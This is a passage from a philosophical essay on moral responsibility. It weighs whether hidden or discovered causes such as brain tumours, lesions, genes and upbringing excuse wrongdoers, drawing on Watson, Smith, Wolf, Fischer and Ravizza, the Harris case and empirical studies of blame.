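Ten years before he wrote about Harris, Watson had also inferred a missing capacity from a missing explanation, in *Skepticism about Weakness of Will* (1977). That argument does not depend on brain abnormalities or extreme cruelty. Watson imagined a woman who takes another drink although it will leave her unfit to meet her obligations. She may be reckless, and knowingly accept the consequences. She may be weak, and drink although she judges that she shouldn't. Or she may be a compulsive drinker who cannot resist. People ordinarily think that the weak drinker could have resisted, and blame her for not doing so, but that the compulsive drinker could not.

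The philosopher Michael Smith points out in *Rational Capacities* that this distinction is crucial to how people allocate responsibility. Someone who has a capacity and fails to use it is responsible for the failure, and someone who lacks the capacity is not. Smith considers two natural answers to Watson's question of what could explain the weak drinker's failure. One is that she changed her mind about whether she had good reason to stop, but then she is reckless rather than weak. The other is that she was unable to form the desire to stop, but then she is no different from the compulsive drinker. Saying that she could have tried harder doesn't help much, because if she thought the effort wasn't worth it, she had changed her mind, and if she couldn't make the effort, she was unable to stop.

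Watson saw no way to explain the drinker's failure and still count it as weakness, and he concluded that people put great moral weight on a distinction that marks no real difference. His reasoning resembles the hidden-cause argument, since it treats the lack of an explanation as a reason to doubt that the person could have done better. But more investigation would not help here. Even if the drinker is completely open about what she was thinking and a psychologist knows her whole life story, any ordinary psychological explanation of her failure seems to turn it into a different kind of failure.

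Martin does not seem to be weak in this way, since nothing suggests that he thought he ought to stop killing and couldn't bring himself to. Smith shows, however, that Watson's problem also arises for beliefs. Suppose two people wrongly believe that they have decisive reason to do something harmful, and only one of them could have seen from the available evidence that he was mistaken. People ordinarily hold only that one responsible. But if he lacked the capacity to use the evidence, he is no worse than the other man, and if he had the capacity, nothing seems to explain why he didn't use it. Martin may believe that strangers' lives don't matter. He had as much evidence as anyone that they do, so the same problem arises for him.

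According to Smith, Watson still held some people to blame for such failures. He proposed to excuse only wrongdoers who lack normal powers of self-control, although those with normal powers could not have acted otherwise on the occasion either. R. Jay Wallace (not the Wallace who wrote about Harris) defended a similar view in 1994 on grounds of fairness. This view would probably make Martin blameworthy, because a man who plans killings patiently and hides them for years must have at least normal self-control. But if the weak drinker really could not have refused that drink, it is hard to see why it would be fair to blame her for taking it just because her self-control is generally normal.

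### Nearby possibilities and the two guards

Smith thinks Watson should never have given up the ordinary distinction. He first argues that Watson's demand for a further explanation is unreasonable. Ordinary psychological explanations mostly show that what someone did was rational in the circumstances. When a person knows what she ought to do, is able to do it and doesn't, no explanation can show that she was rational, because she wasn't. There may be nothing more to say about her psychology than that she had the capacity and failed to use it.

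J. L. Austin had made a similar point about golf in his 1956 lecture *Ifs and Cans*. A good golfer who misses a very short putt may be annoyed with himself because he could have holed it. He means that he had the ability to hole it in those very conditions, not that he would have holed it if they had been different. People sometimes fail at things they are able to do. Few would infer from a single miss that he can't putt, even if neither he nor his coach could say what went wrong.

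This removes some of the mystery, but we still need a way to distinguish a golfer who can putt from one who can't. Even when psychology can't explain the failure, an event in the brain may, and we would then need to know whether that event removed the capacity. Smith therefore adds an account of what it is to have a capacity. He uses the idea of a possible world, which is a complete way that things might have been. Roughly, if a person has a capacity but fails to use it, he still succeeds in many nearby possible worlds, while a person who lacks the capacity does not. This account is compatible with determinism, because Smith requires only that the person succeeds in situations that differ slightly, not that he could have succeeded with exactly the same past and laws of nature.

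Suppose two prison guards, Colin and Frank, each hit a prisoner who has just sworn at them. Neither can say why he did it or had a grudge against the prisoner. Doctors find nothing wrong with either man, and their childhoods were unremarkable. The governor then watches recordings of the last 100 times a prisoner swore at each guard in much the same way. Colin held back 95 times and Frank never did. The two blows are equally unexplained, but it would be very odd to say that Colin was unable to hold back. On Smith's account, Colin's record is good evidence that small changes to the situation would have led him to do so. If he had looked at the prisoner's face for a moment longer, or remembered his training, he probably would not have hit him.

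Smith is more precise about what makes these possibilities nearby. Colin can control himself by attending to or imagining certain things, and the relevant possibilities are those in which he does so. If Frank has no such powers, nothing in him determines what using them would be like. We can still imagine him holding back, perhaps after a religious conversion or a completely different upbringing, but these possibilities are far from what actually happened and have little in common with one another.

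Even for Colin, the governor can't settle the matter from the record alone. Suppose that a faulty lamp was flickering on the five occasions when he hit someone, on none of the 95 when he held back, and again this time. He nearly always holds back if every occasion on which a prisoner swears at him counts as similar, but never does if only those with the flickering lamp count. Smith's account suggests that the choice between these depends on what the flicker does to him. If it merely irritates him, he still had his usual ways of controlling himself and failed to use them, but if it causes a brief seizure in which he can't attend to anything, he lost them for a moment and has an excuse. The governor would need to know which it does, and while the blow remains unexplained she can't even be certain that there was no such lamp. The 95 successes only make it much more reasonable to think that he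 could have held back than that he couldn't.

Colin might also complain that his blow was a fluke, like the missed putt, and that it is unfair to blame him for bad luck. The comparison is weak because the golfer was trying to hole the ball, whereas Colin hit the prisoner on purpose and, at least for that second, showed no regard for him. So his blow expresses the ill will that people resent, even though he usually shows none.

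Frank is a greater problem for Smith. People learn more about Frank's character from his blow than about Colin's from his, because Frank always acts this way. But if Frank's record shows that he lacks the capacity to hold back, Smith's account excuses him and only Colin is at fault, so the worse guard again escapes blame. The same could happen with Martin, since the hard cases are people with a settled tendency to do harm, who are much more like Frank than Colin.

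The best reply on Smith's behalf is that Frank's record is weaker evidence than it seems. We know Colin can hold back because he did so 95 times, but Frank may have failed to hold back all 100 times only because he never wanted to. Suppose the governor finds another 20 recordings. In each, a prisoner swore at Frank while the governor was standing beside him, and Frank held back. Evidently he can hold back when his job depends on it. He might still be unable to see the prisoner's pain as a reason to do so, in which case he could respond to some reasons but not to moral ones. But his record of hitting people is not enough to show this. If he comforts a colleague who has hurt himself, for example, he presumably knows that pain matters, and nothing obvious prevents him from applying this to prisoners.

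Smith's view of holding someone responsible also fits the two guards fairly well. He thinks it means judging that the person did harm without justification or excuse, and remembering this so as to trust him less if a pattern develops. The governor could do this with Colin, whom she had reason to trust. If Frank has no capacity to hold back, she would do better to move him away from prisoners, as she might remove a dog that bites, and her decision would express no disappointment in him. But if he behaves whenever she is watching, she can reasonably feel that he has abused her trust.

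### Capacities that depend on other people

Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit's *The Hard Problem of Responsibility* (2015) offers what Smith describes as a different but related response to Watson. McGeer and Pettit agree that wrongdoers can have capacities they fail to use, but they think a person's capacity to respond to reasons depends partly on other people. People can respond to reasons partly because they are sensitive to how others will react if they don't. Someone who tells a wrongdoer "You could have done otherwise" therefore both reports a fact about him and urges him on, as a coach might by telling a player that he could have made an easy shot. Being open to such urging helps sustain the capacity.

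On this view the governor can learn something about Frank by confronting him. Suppose she tells him that he could have held back and that the prisoner deserved better. If he is ashamed, and over the next few months starts to control himself even when she isn't there, he was probably more responsive than his record suggested. If he only becomes more careful about the cameras, she has learned that he responds to threats. If nothing changes, she still won't know whether he can't respond or refuses to, as Harris seemed to.

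One may object that this comes too late to show that Frank was to blame for the original blow. If the governor's complaint gave him a capacity he had lacked, it seems unfair to blame him for what he did without it. McGeer and Pettit can answer that Frank already lived among people who would object to what he did, and could have thought of their objections before he hit anyone. But this answer works only if he was already open to such objections, and his later improvement is evidence, though not proof, that he was. The view may also seem close to the one Strawson rejected, on which blame is just a way of regulating people's behaviour, but it differs in that this kind of urging is supposed to work through the person's grasp of the reasons, and not merely as training.

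Martin killed in secret, so nobody had the chance to confront him until his arrest. He must have thought about how other people would react, because he took trouble to avoid their reactions, but as far as anyone knows he saw them only as a danger. It would help to know whether he ever spared someone for that person's own sake. Suppose he once let a victim go because she talked about her children, when it would have been safe to kill her. He would still have no known motive for the other killings, but it would be much harder to believe that he was incapable of responding to the people he killed.

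## Does finding a cause lessen blame?

Suppose that ten years after Martin's trial a scan reveals damage in his brain. His defender could then point to a known cause instead of inferring a hidden one from the lack of any other explanation. Many people would feel that this changes what Martin deserves. But the scan would show only that something was wrong with his brain, not whether he could have responded to moral demands, which has usually been harder to determine in real cases.

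### A tumour that grew back

The neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published the best-known case of this kind in 2003. Their patient, a 40-year-old American schoolteacher, had started collecting child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. After his conviction he could avoid prison by completing a treatment programme, but he was expelled for propositioning staff and other patients. Just before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache. According to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, he leered at the nurses and talked about raping his landlady. Doctors found an egg-sized tumour pressing on his right frontal lobe.

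When surgeons removed the tumour, his sexual urges faded. He completed a treatment programme and went home to his family. Some months later the headaches came back, and he began secretly collecting pornography again. The tumour had regrown. Surgeons removed it again, and the urges went away.

This is very good evidence that the tumour caused the behaviour. If he had offended once while he had a tumour, it might have been a coincidence, but his behaviour is unlikely to have changed by chance each time the tumour came or went. Few cases are as clear. Charles Whitman, who murdered 16 people in Texas in 1966, also had a brain tumour, but doctors found it only after the police had shot him dead, so nobody could remove it and see whether he changed.

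The evidence that the teacher had lost a capacity is weaker, though still considerable. He understood that what he was doing was wrong, and took trouble to hide it. If he lost anything, it was the ability to act on what he understood. The best sign of this is that he was expelled from the programme because he couldn't stop propositioning people, even though he badly wanted to stay out of prison. But his secrecy shows that he had some control over himself when he might be caught.

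It also matters whether the tumour gave him new desires or weakened his control over old ones. Burns thought the question was difficult, but told CBS News that the tumour might have "released some pre-existing urges". Other cases also suggest this. Mohnke and colleagues reviewed such cases in 2014 and found none in which brain disease had led specifically to paedophilia. Most of the patients had become more sexual in general, more impulsive or different in personality. The teacher fits this pattern, since he also pursued adult women.

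If the tumour had only given the teacher a sexual desire for children and left his self-control intact, he would have been in much the same position as a man who has had that desire all his life. People expect such a man not to act on it, and they blame him if he does. So the teacher's excuse depends on his loss of control, and the tumour helps him mainly by making that loss easier to believe. A man born with equally poor control would have as good an excuse, but he would find it much harder to convince anyone.

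People may also go easier on the teacher because surgery made him safe. That is a good reason to let him go home, but it does not affect how much he was to blame. A burglar who loses the use of his legs is no longer a threat, but he is still just as much to blame for his past burglaries.

### Lesions in different places

In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (2017), Darby, Horn and colleagues looked for something that such cases have in common. They studied 17 people who had committed crimes after a brain lesion, an area of damage from an injury, a tumour or another cause. The lesions were in quite different places. The researchers used scans of healthy people at rest to find which other parts of the brain normally rise and fall in activity together with the site of each lesion. They found that all 17 sites were connected in this way to a single network. A further 23 cases,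 where it was less certain that the lesion came before the crimes, fitted the same pattern.

According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Can Brain Lesions Contribute to Criminal Behavior?*, the network includes regions involved in morality, judging what things are worth and understanding other people's minds, but not regions involved in empathy or cognitive control. This is a little surprising, because the schoolteacher's trouble seemed to be control. It suggests that many of these people had come to care about the wrong things, or too little about the right ones, rather than lost the power to restrain themselves.

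But the study cannot show that any of the 17 had lost a capacity. The connections came from the brains of healthy volunteers, and the researchers did not test what the offenders themselves could understand or resist. They also started with people who had committed crimes, so they could not tell how many people with similar lesions commit no crimes. Only a small fraction of patients with a lesion in any given part of the brain commit crimes. Michael Fox, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that nobody yet knew how well the network would predict criminal behaviour.

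Suppose that 100 people have a lesion somewhere in this network and five of them commit serious crimes. The lesion may well have contributed to all five people's crimes, but the good behaviour of the other 95 means that having a lesion in the network isn't enough to show that someone couldn't help committing a crime. The five may still have been unable to behave well, because their damage may have been worse. The team did not claim that a lesion alone was enough, and SciTechDaily reported a comment that a lesion cannot determine whether we should hold someone legally responsible, and that society has to decide this.

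Later research gives the network some support but also complicates the findings. *The origins of evil* reanalysed the same 17 lesions, using 143 brain-imaging experiments with more than 5,900 antisocial people. The maps for the different lesions overlapped by 29.4% at most, which suggests that the offenders differed a good deal from one another. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* sorted patients who had become aggressive after brain damage into two groups. Of the 30 patients known to have committed crimes, 25 fell into the same group, whose network closely resembled the one Darby and colleagues had found. But nearly half of that group (22 of 47) had no reported crimes, although their damage was broadly similar.

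Learning what capacities a patient has requires examining that patient. The neurologist Mendez examined four people who had broken the law after developing frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the front and sides of the brain. All four were fully conscious and could understand what they were doing and what might happen to them. They knew the moral rules but did not feel concerned enough to be deterred.

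This comes closer to showing a lost capacity than anything in the network studies. If a woman who has always been honest starts stealing from shops in front of the staff, knows that it is wrong and feels nothing about it, her knowledge no longer seems to affect what she does. Blaming her would be harsh. Still, feeling no concern is not quite the same as being unable to stop, and plenty of healthy thieves feel little concern either. It is plausible that the dementia patients couldn't have stopped, because a known disease is destroying the parts of the brain that such concern depends on, and because they did not even act in their own interests.

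### What the courts said about Harris's brain

Robert Harris's lawyers eventually argued that his brain was damaged too, but the evidence was mixed. In 1971 an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, suggested damage in two areas, and the doctor who read it attributed this to years of sniffing glue and solvents. A second EEG in 1977, the year before the murders, was normal. Judge Brunetti (1990) set out this history in *Harris v. Vasquez*, when a federal appeals court turned down Harris's third petition.

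According to the same ruling, a psychiatrist, Wait Griswold, interviewed Harris on the night of his arrest and concluded that he had been able to tell right from wrong when he killed the boys, and also "to adhere to the right". These abilities are roughly the two halves of moral responsiveness. However, Griswold was working at the request of the district attorney, and a few hours is not much time to discover whether Harris could have held back.

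By 1990 Harris had found psychiatrists who disagreed. The court rejected their evidence mostly because he had brought it too late and because it offered new opinions rather than new facts. His trial lawyer had known about the abnormal EEG but had not used the EEG because Harris was claiming that his brother had done the killing. The judges also feared that if new psychiatric opinions were enough to reopen a case, any defendant could find an expert to supply them. These may be good reasons for a court, but they don't show whether Harris was able to respond to moral demands.

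The court did mention that Harris had told another prisoner he killed the boys because they could identify him. This is a terrible reason, but anyone can understand it, and it shows that he was reasons-responsive at least where his own safety was concerned. According to Agule (2017), in *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, the judges in another ruling addressed his capacities directly. They held that Harris's conditions had left him able to understand the consequences of his actions and to refrain from these crimes. They also worried that some diagnosis might be found in every case as vicious as his.

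In Harris's 1992 plea for mercy, his lawyers mainly argued that foetal alcohol syndrome, which a mother's drinking in pregnancy can cause, had left him unable to control his impulses (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Governor Pete Wilson replied that Harris had planned the bank robbery for two months, practised shooting and killed the boys to get rid of witnesses (Los Angeles Times, *Governor’s Excerpts*). The clemency hearing did little to test the medical claim. The prosecutor could have brought experts to dispute it, but he instead brought five members of the victims' families, hoping that the governor would see their grief (Los Angeles Times, *Families of Harris’ Victims Can’t Hold Back the Tears*).

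Wilson's reply is weaker than it looks, because someone can plan a robbery carefully and still lose control during it. Agule suspects that this is roughly what happened. Harris's brother testified that the shootings surprised him. A child who is constantly in danger and unprotected may grow up to overreact to threats. The two boys were a threat to Harris because they could identify him. On this view, Harris could be fully responsible for the robbery but somewhat less responsible for the murders, which were far worse.

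The details of the shootings count against this. After chasing down one boy and coming back for the other, Harris took his brother's rifle and fired another shot. Panic might explain one shot, but it's harder to believe that Harris never had a chance to stop. Agule himself allows that Harris may have had enough control to be responsible. Even if every diagnosis was correct, the doctors had found things that probably helped make Harris violent, but had not shown that he was unable to let the boys walk away.

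### How people react to explanations

People ordinarily soften their blame without waiting for evidence about the agent's capacities. In *Explaining Away Responsibility*, Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005) gave college students and suburban residents short stories about people who had behaved badly. Each story included a cause, either physiological, such as a chemical imbalance, or experiential, such as abusive parents. The researchers also varied how uniformly people with the same cause behaved this way, and whether the threat of punishment tended to deter them.

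Participants excused people more when the cause was physiological than when it was an experience. They were also more likely to call the behaviour "automatic" and less likely to mention willpower or character. How uniformly the cause led to the behaviour had a smaller effect, as did deterrence, which mattered only when the cause was physiological.

If nine out of ten people with abusive parents turned violent, but only one in ten people with a certain chemical imbalance did, the abusive parents would be much better evidence that someone couldn't help it. Yet the results of *Explaining away responsibility* suggest that many people would see the chemical imbalance as the better excuse, which looks like the wrong way round. They seem to think of a chemical as something that acts on a person and a bad childhood as something a person can rise above, but a childhood can affect behaviour only by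 changing the brain.

Reading about the brain may affect people's judgements even when they learn nothing about the wrongdoer. Shariff and colleagues found that a mechanistic account of human decisions shifted people's moral and legal judgements, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reported. It is unclear whether this was because the account made decisions seem determined or mechanical. Either way, a general article on neuroscience doesn't show what a particular defendant was able to do.

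Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) asked 181 American state judges to sentence a fictional man for aggravated battery. All the judges learned that he was a psychopath, and some also read expert evidence about the genetic and neurological causes of his condition. That evidence shortened the average sentence from about 14 years to about 13. But the judges who read it did not consider him any less morally or legally responsible.

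Later studies found even less effect. When Fuss, Dressing and Briken repeated the experiment with German judges in 2015, genetic evidence lowered the judges' estimates of the man's legal responsibility, but did not change the sentences they gave or their views about his moral responsibility and free will. In two further experiments with 1,161 members of the public, neither neurological explanations of a psychopath's behaviour nor pictures of the brain made people recommend milder punishments, though people did think he was less dangerous and more likely to benefit from treatment.

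So the effect Monterosso and colleagues found may not carry over to sentencing, at least for violent psychopaths. The two results are compatible, because someone can feel a man is a little less to blame and still want him locked up for just as long. The judges and jurors also knew the offender was a psychopath before they read any explanation, and that alone may have been enough for most of them to make up their minds.

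### The two racists

In *Good Selves, True Selves*, Faraci and Shoemaker tested whether a cause changes how much people blame someone because it changes what the act seems to reveal about him. In one story, Tom grows up on an isolated island in Louisiana, where everyone teaches him that non-white people are inferior and that he ought to humiliate them. As an adult, he sees a black man fall over in the street and spits on him. In a second story, Tom does the same, but he grew up in New Orleans, where he learned to respect everybody equally, and later decided to become a racist.

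On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the Tom from the island an average of 5.4 for blame and the Tom from New Orleans 6.68. A racist upbringing lowered blame, but not by much. On OUPblog, Shoemaker describes a similar result, in which people thought that a deprived upbringing made a dictator's cruel son less to blame, but "only a little bit". When Tom instead helped the man up, against his own racist beliefs, the upbringing did not lower praise. The Tom from the island averaged 5.4 for praise and the Tom from New Orleans 4.28.

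Faraci and Shoemaker then repeated the experiment with 307 people and also asked how far the act expressed the person Tom "really is deep down inside". As with blame and praise, a racist upbringing made the bad act seem less expressive of Tom's true self but did not have this effect for the good act. A statistical analysis indicated that the judgements about his true self explained part of the difference in blame and praise. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the same people answered both questions and may have tried to be consistent.

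Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that onlookers give a wrongdoer the benefit of the doubt when they can easily find an explanation outside him. When they can't find one, they take the badness to be his own. If this explanation is right, people treat a cause partly as a matter of attributability. They suppose that the spitting came from the island as well as from Tom.

According to the hidden-cause argument, the lack of an explanation should count in Martin's favour, but these results suggest that it makes people blame him more. The Tom from New Orleans resembles Martin on a smaller scale, since nothing in the story explains why a boy who learned to respect everyone should become a proud racist, and participants gave him nearly the highest possible score. But one of the paper's referees noticed that this Tom knowingly went against a good upbringing, so people may have blamed him for that choice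 rather than because they couldn't explain it. It would help to test a third Tom whose upbringing the story doesn't mention.

The participants were also only onlookers, and it is easier to be generous when you are not the one who was harmed. Faraci and Shoemaker suspect that the two Toms might have got the same score if participants had imagined being the man on the ground.

### Ignorance, causes and pity

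According to a French proverb, to understand all is to forgive all. In *Explanation and Condemnation*, the philosopher Ward Jones asks which kinds of understanding weaken people's condemnation. Some clearly don't, such as learning that a man pushed his colleague down the stairs because he wanted to see her in pain. We then understand why he did it and condemn him all the more.

Learning that someone acted in ignorance weakens condemnation. Suppose a man throws away a crumpled piece of paper without knowing that his friend has written a poem on it. She may still think he should have looked, but she will resent him less than if he had destroyed the poem to hurt her. Jones combines this with an idea that the philosopher Raimond Gaita takes from Socrates, that nobody who fully understood how precious each human being is could set out to harm one. If so, even a sadist acts in ignorance, and people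 who saw him this way would probably condemn him a little less.

Gaita does not think this kind of ignorance would interest a court, and it does little to excuse Martin. If all cruel people have it, it gives no reason to blame Martin less than the others. He would need to show that he was unable to learn what a stranger's life is worth. Whether that inability would exempt him is also the main question about psychopaths.

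Jones argues that a cause does not make someone less responsible merely by influencing him, because being influenced is not the same as losing control. If a seizure makes a boy's arm fly out and hit his brother, the seizure explains the whole movement, and nobody blames the boy because he did not do anything. But suppose the boy hits his brother to make him cry, and we learn that their father often hits the boy in the same way. The father's violence influenced the boy without forcing him, so he is still responsible, on Jones's view, and no less so because of that influence. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz made a similar point about a woman whose lawyers blamed premenstrual syndrome for her assault on a police officer, noting that most women with the syndrome don't assault anyone.

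Jones thinks partial causes weaken condemnation mainly by arousing pity. We feel sorry for the boy because his father hits him, and that pity makes us less indignant. But a juror who overcame a violent childhood himself may be harder on a defendant who didn't. Causes that arouse no pity should make little difference, which fits the case of the swindler whose happy childhood gave him the confidence to cheat people.

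Jones says that these are conjectures that psychologists would have to test. The results of Monterosso and colleagues, which he does not discuss, fit them only in part. Having abusive parents is surely more pitiable than having a chemical imbalance, so if pity alone explained the excuses, participants should have excused the abused people more, but they excused them less. This is probably because they treated the chemical imbalance like the seizure. They called the behaviour automatic, as if the chemical had produced it without the person doing anything, although the stories mentioned only a cause. So a cause that does not show that the wrongdoer lacked any capacity may still lead people to blame him less, either because they feel sorry for him or because they forget that he acted at all.

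### Inherited tendencies

Genes are a harder kind of cause, because there is no time before a person had them. Some people inherit a stronger tendency to antisocial conduct than others, and nobody chooses their genes. The psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden argues in her 2026 book *Original Sin* that this bad luck should make us less eager to see wrongdoers suffer, but that we can still hold them accountable for the harm they do.

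Suppose a man inherits a violent temper and breaks another man's jaw in a bar. It seems fair to tell him that he had no right to do it, and to make him pay for the treatment. It is less clear what is gained by wanting him to be miserable in prison, if his critics are calmer partly because they inherited better tempers.

A genetic tendency is quite different from the schoolteacher's tumour, however. It usually consists of many small influences that raise the chance of bad behaviour, and most people who have it never do anything terrible. Friends can't say that the genes changed him, or hope that surgery will bring back the man they knew. Some people may even conclude that he was born bad and that the violence shows who he is. In a series of experiments with the general public, Appelbaum and colleagues found that genetic explanations had no effect, perhaps because these reactions cancel out.

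Harden's argument also supports mercy for all wrongdoers, not just the worst. Everyone has genes they did not choose, including the woman who poisons her uncle for his money. If genetic luck is a reason not to want Martin to suffer, it is also a reason not to want her to suffer. That may be a good argument for punishing everyone more mildly, but it does not show that Martin is less to blame than she is.

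### Every act has causes

The simplest argument that a discovered cause excuses someone is that any cause does. On this view, if something made a person do harm, it wasn't really up to them. The usual reply is that every act has causes, so nobody would ever be to blame for anything. Some philosophers accept that conclusion for other reasons. But most people who want to excuse the schoolteacher still want to blame the poisoner, and they need to explain how the two cases differ.

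The difference can't be that his behaviour came from his brain, because hers did too. If a scan showed which cells were active when she thought about the inheritance, we would learn where in her brain her greed was, but we already knew it had to be somewhere. The difference also can't be that he didn't choose the cause, since she probably never chose to be greedy.

Finding a cause lessens blame if the cause took away the agent's ability to avoid the harm or made avoiding it much harder. Suppose that two drivers take the same new medicine, and neither has any warning of its side effects. It makes Anna fall asleep at the wheel, and she hits a cyclist. It makes Peter irritable, and he hits a cyclist while overtaking much too closely because he can't be bothered to wait. The medicine caused both accidents, but the two drivers don't have the same excuse. Anna has a complete excuse, because she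 could not see the cyclist or do anything to avoid him. Peter could see the cyclist and could have waited. He has some excuse if the medicine made it much harder than usual to be patient, and how good an excuse depends on how much harder it was.

Whether Peter is to blame depends on whether he still had the ordinary ability to notice that he was putting someone in danger and to slow down. A complete account of the causes doesn't by itself take that ability away. One could object that such an account would show that, given the exact state of his brain, he couldn't have waited either. But a complete account of the brain of a driver who did wait would explain her behaviour in the same way, and nobody would conclude that she was unable to overtake.

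Learning the cause of an act does not make the act any more caused than it was before. Jones points out that someone can believe in a general way that everything has a cause and still resent people, yet feel quite differently on learning the cause of a particular act. This change in feeling is easy to understand, because a particular cause is more vivid than a general belief. The schoolteacher's behaviour already had a cause when the programme expelled him, although everyone then thought he simply wouldn't control himself. The tumour mattered because it gave them a reason to think he couldn't control himself.

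Martin's doctors would likewise need to know whether his brain was damaged before the first murder, and what the damage left him unable to do. If he had been a gentle man until an injury at 30, and afterwards could not see why it mattered when his own children cried, he would have a strong case for being blamed less.

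## Can someone be blamed who cannot grasp moral reasons?

Many philosophers would accept that defence, because they think it is unfair to blame a man who cannot see why other people matter. Others would reply that a man who sees nothing wrong with making children cry is exactly the kind of man people ought to blame. The hidden-cause argument depends on who is right, because even proof that a defect had left Martin unable to grasp moral reasons would excuse him only if blame requires that ability.

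### JoJo and the fairness of blame

The standard case is Susan Wolf's 1987 example of JoJo. Jo, an evil dictator, brings up his son JoJo to follow his example, and JoJo grows up to imprison and torture people. Nobody forces him to do this, and he is happy to be someone who wants to. Wolf still thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

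Her reasoning, combined with later work on fairness, gives this argument:

1. To blame someone is to demand that they should have behaved better, and to expose them to resentment or worse because they didn't.
2. It is unfair to do this to someone who could not recognise the moral reasons for behaving better, or could not act on them.
3. JoJo could not recognise those reasons.
4. So it is unfair to blame JoJo.

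JoJo's childhood does not appear in the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it matters to Wolf only because of the inability it produced, and that she would also exempt anyone else who "could not help but be mistaken" about their values. A man with ordinary parents and the same blindness would therefore be exempt, so Martin could use this argument if he really is that blind.

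Philosophers who accept the first two premises hold the capacity view. R. Jay Wallace, for example, requires a responsible person to be able "to grasp and apply moral reasons" and to govern his behaviour by them (quoted in Russell 2004, *Responsibility and the Condition of Moral Sense*). David Brink and Dana Nelkin also base responsibility on the agent's capacities, although Nelkin, like Wolf, has questioned whether praise requires the same capacities as blame.

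The second premise is attractive. For example, a teacher who knows that a boy is colour-blind shouldn't tell him off for painting the grass red. But telling the boy off does something to him, whereas a prisoner in one of JoJo's cells can resent JoJo silently. It is hard to see how that resentment could be unfair to JoJo, who will never know about it.

A defender of the capacity view could answer that the resentment would be mistaken rather than unfair. Strabbing argued in 2019 that resenting someone is partly thinking that he could have acted with more good will. If JoJo could not have done so, the prisoner's resentment includes a false thought, even if the resentment does JoJo no harm. This argument is better than the one from fairness, but it depends on a debatable claim about what resentment is. The prisoner may only be thinking, correctly, that JoJo treats him as worthless.

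The third premise is easy to grant in Wolf's story but would be very hard to establish for a real person. A real JoJo would know what pain is like and hear people begging him to stop. Some children of brutal parents come to reject their parents' values. A JoJo who could have done the same but enjoyed his power too much to think about it would not be exempt from blame on the capacity view.

### Fischer and Ravizza's test

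The capacity view needs a standard for how much responsiveness is enough. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most influential answer in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They started from an example Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Suppose Black wants Jones to rob a shop, and will interfere with Jones's brain to make him do it if Jones shows any sign of deciding not to. Jones decides to rob the shop for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have avoided the robbery, but he seems just as responsible for it as any other robber.

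Fischer and Ravizza concluded that responsibility depends on the process that actually produced the act, which they call the mechanism, and not on whether the agent could have acted otherwise. Jones acted on his ordinary deliberation. If Black had been absent and Jones had faced different reasons, that deliberation might have led him to go home. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, an agent is responsible if the mechanism is his own, which depends on his history, and is moderately responsive to reasons.

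Fischer and Ravizza's "moderately" responsive mechanism must meet a fairly high standard for recognising reasons but only a low one for acting on them. If it had to respond to every sufficient reason, hardly anyone who did wrong would be responsible, because there was usually a sufficient reason not to do it. If responding to one conceivable reason were enough, a man with wildly disordered thinking might count as responsible.

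A burglar about to break into a house meets the first standard only if he recognises reasons in a pattern that other people can understand. If he would see an alarm as a good enough reason to stay away, he should also see an alarm and a guard dog as one. Some of the reasons he recognises must be moral, such as the fact that the family can't afford to replace what he takes. A burglar who understands alarms and dogs perfectly but can't see why the family's loss matters fails the standard, even though he is reasons-responsive in many ways.

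The second standard requires only that the same mechanism would lead the burglar to act on a good reason in at least some situations. Frank, the prison guard who hit prisoners except when the governor was beside him, easily meets it. If he also recognises that a prisoner's pain is a reason to hold back, Fischer and Ravizza can blame him even though he has never held back for that reason.

This requirement may be too easy to meet. Suppose a man is so terrified of water that he would enter a pond only to escape a gunman. He sees a child drowning, knows he ought to wade in, and can't bring himself to do it. The fact that he would enter the pond to escape a gunman is poor evidence that he could have done so for the child. McKenna, Watson, Alfred Mele and other critics have focused on this difference between recognising reasons and acting on them. Frank differs from the terrified man in this respect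 only if something besides the governor's presence could have moved Frank.

### Contempt without understanding

Attributionists reject the second premise of the argument about JoJo. They include T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert, and they think that when an act is attributable to someone in the right way, nothing more is needed to hold him accountable for it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

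1. Blame responds to what an act expresses about how much other people matter to the agent.
2. Someone who knowingly hurts another person for his own ends treats her pain as no reason to stop, whether or not he is able to see that it is one.
3. So it can be appropriate to blame him even if he is unable to see it.

Scanlon's version relies on what he calls judgment-sensitive attitudes, which an ideally rational person would have only when she judged there was enough reason for them. We can sensibly ask a man to justify his contempt for foreigners, but not his height. According to Scanlon, a man who cannot see why my injury should count against what he does "still holds that this doesn't count against it". Angela Smith applies the same idea to a much smaller fault. She once forgot a close friend's birthday, and both of them felt she owed an apology, although she had never chosen to forget.

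Attributionists make a convincing point about victims. If a mugger broke a woman's arm and someone told her that he showed her no contempt because he cannot understand why her arm matters, she could reasonably answer that a man who thinks her arm is worth less than her purse has shown her contempt. Talbert and others also suggest that blame is a form of moral protest. A prisoner who scratched "This is wrong" on the wall of JoJo's cell would be right to protest at how JoJo treats him, even if JoJo read the words every day without understanding them.

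Levy objects that attributionists confuse being bad with being blameworthy. A person can't flout a requirement he doesn't grasp, so a psychopath who doesn't grasp the moral demand challenges his victim's standing only in the sense that a tsunami might. Levy asks us to suppose that plants can suffer a morally important kind of harm, but nobody knows it. People who pick roses would then be causing a great deal of harm without flouting any requirement or showing contempt for roses.

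The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because people who pick roses don't know that the roses suffer, while the mugger knows that he is hurting the woman. The cases would be alike only if people discovered that the roses were in agony and kept picking them because they could not see why agony mattered. It would be much more natural to call that callous. The tsunami is even less like the mugger, because it makes no judgments about what anyone's arm is worth.

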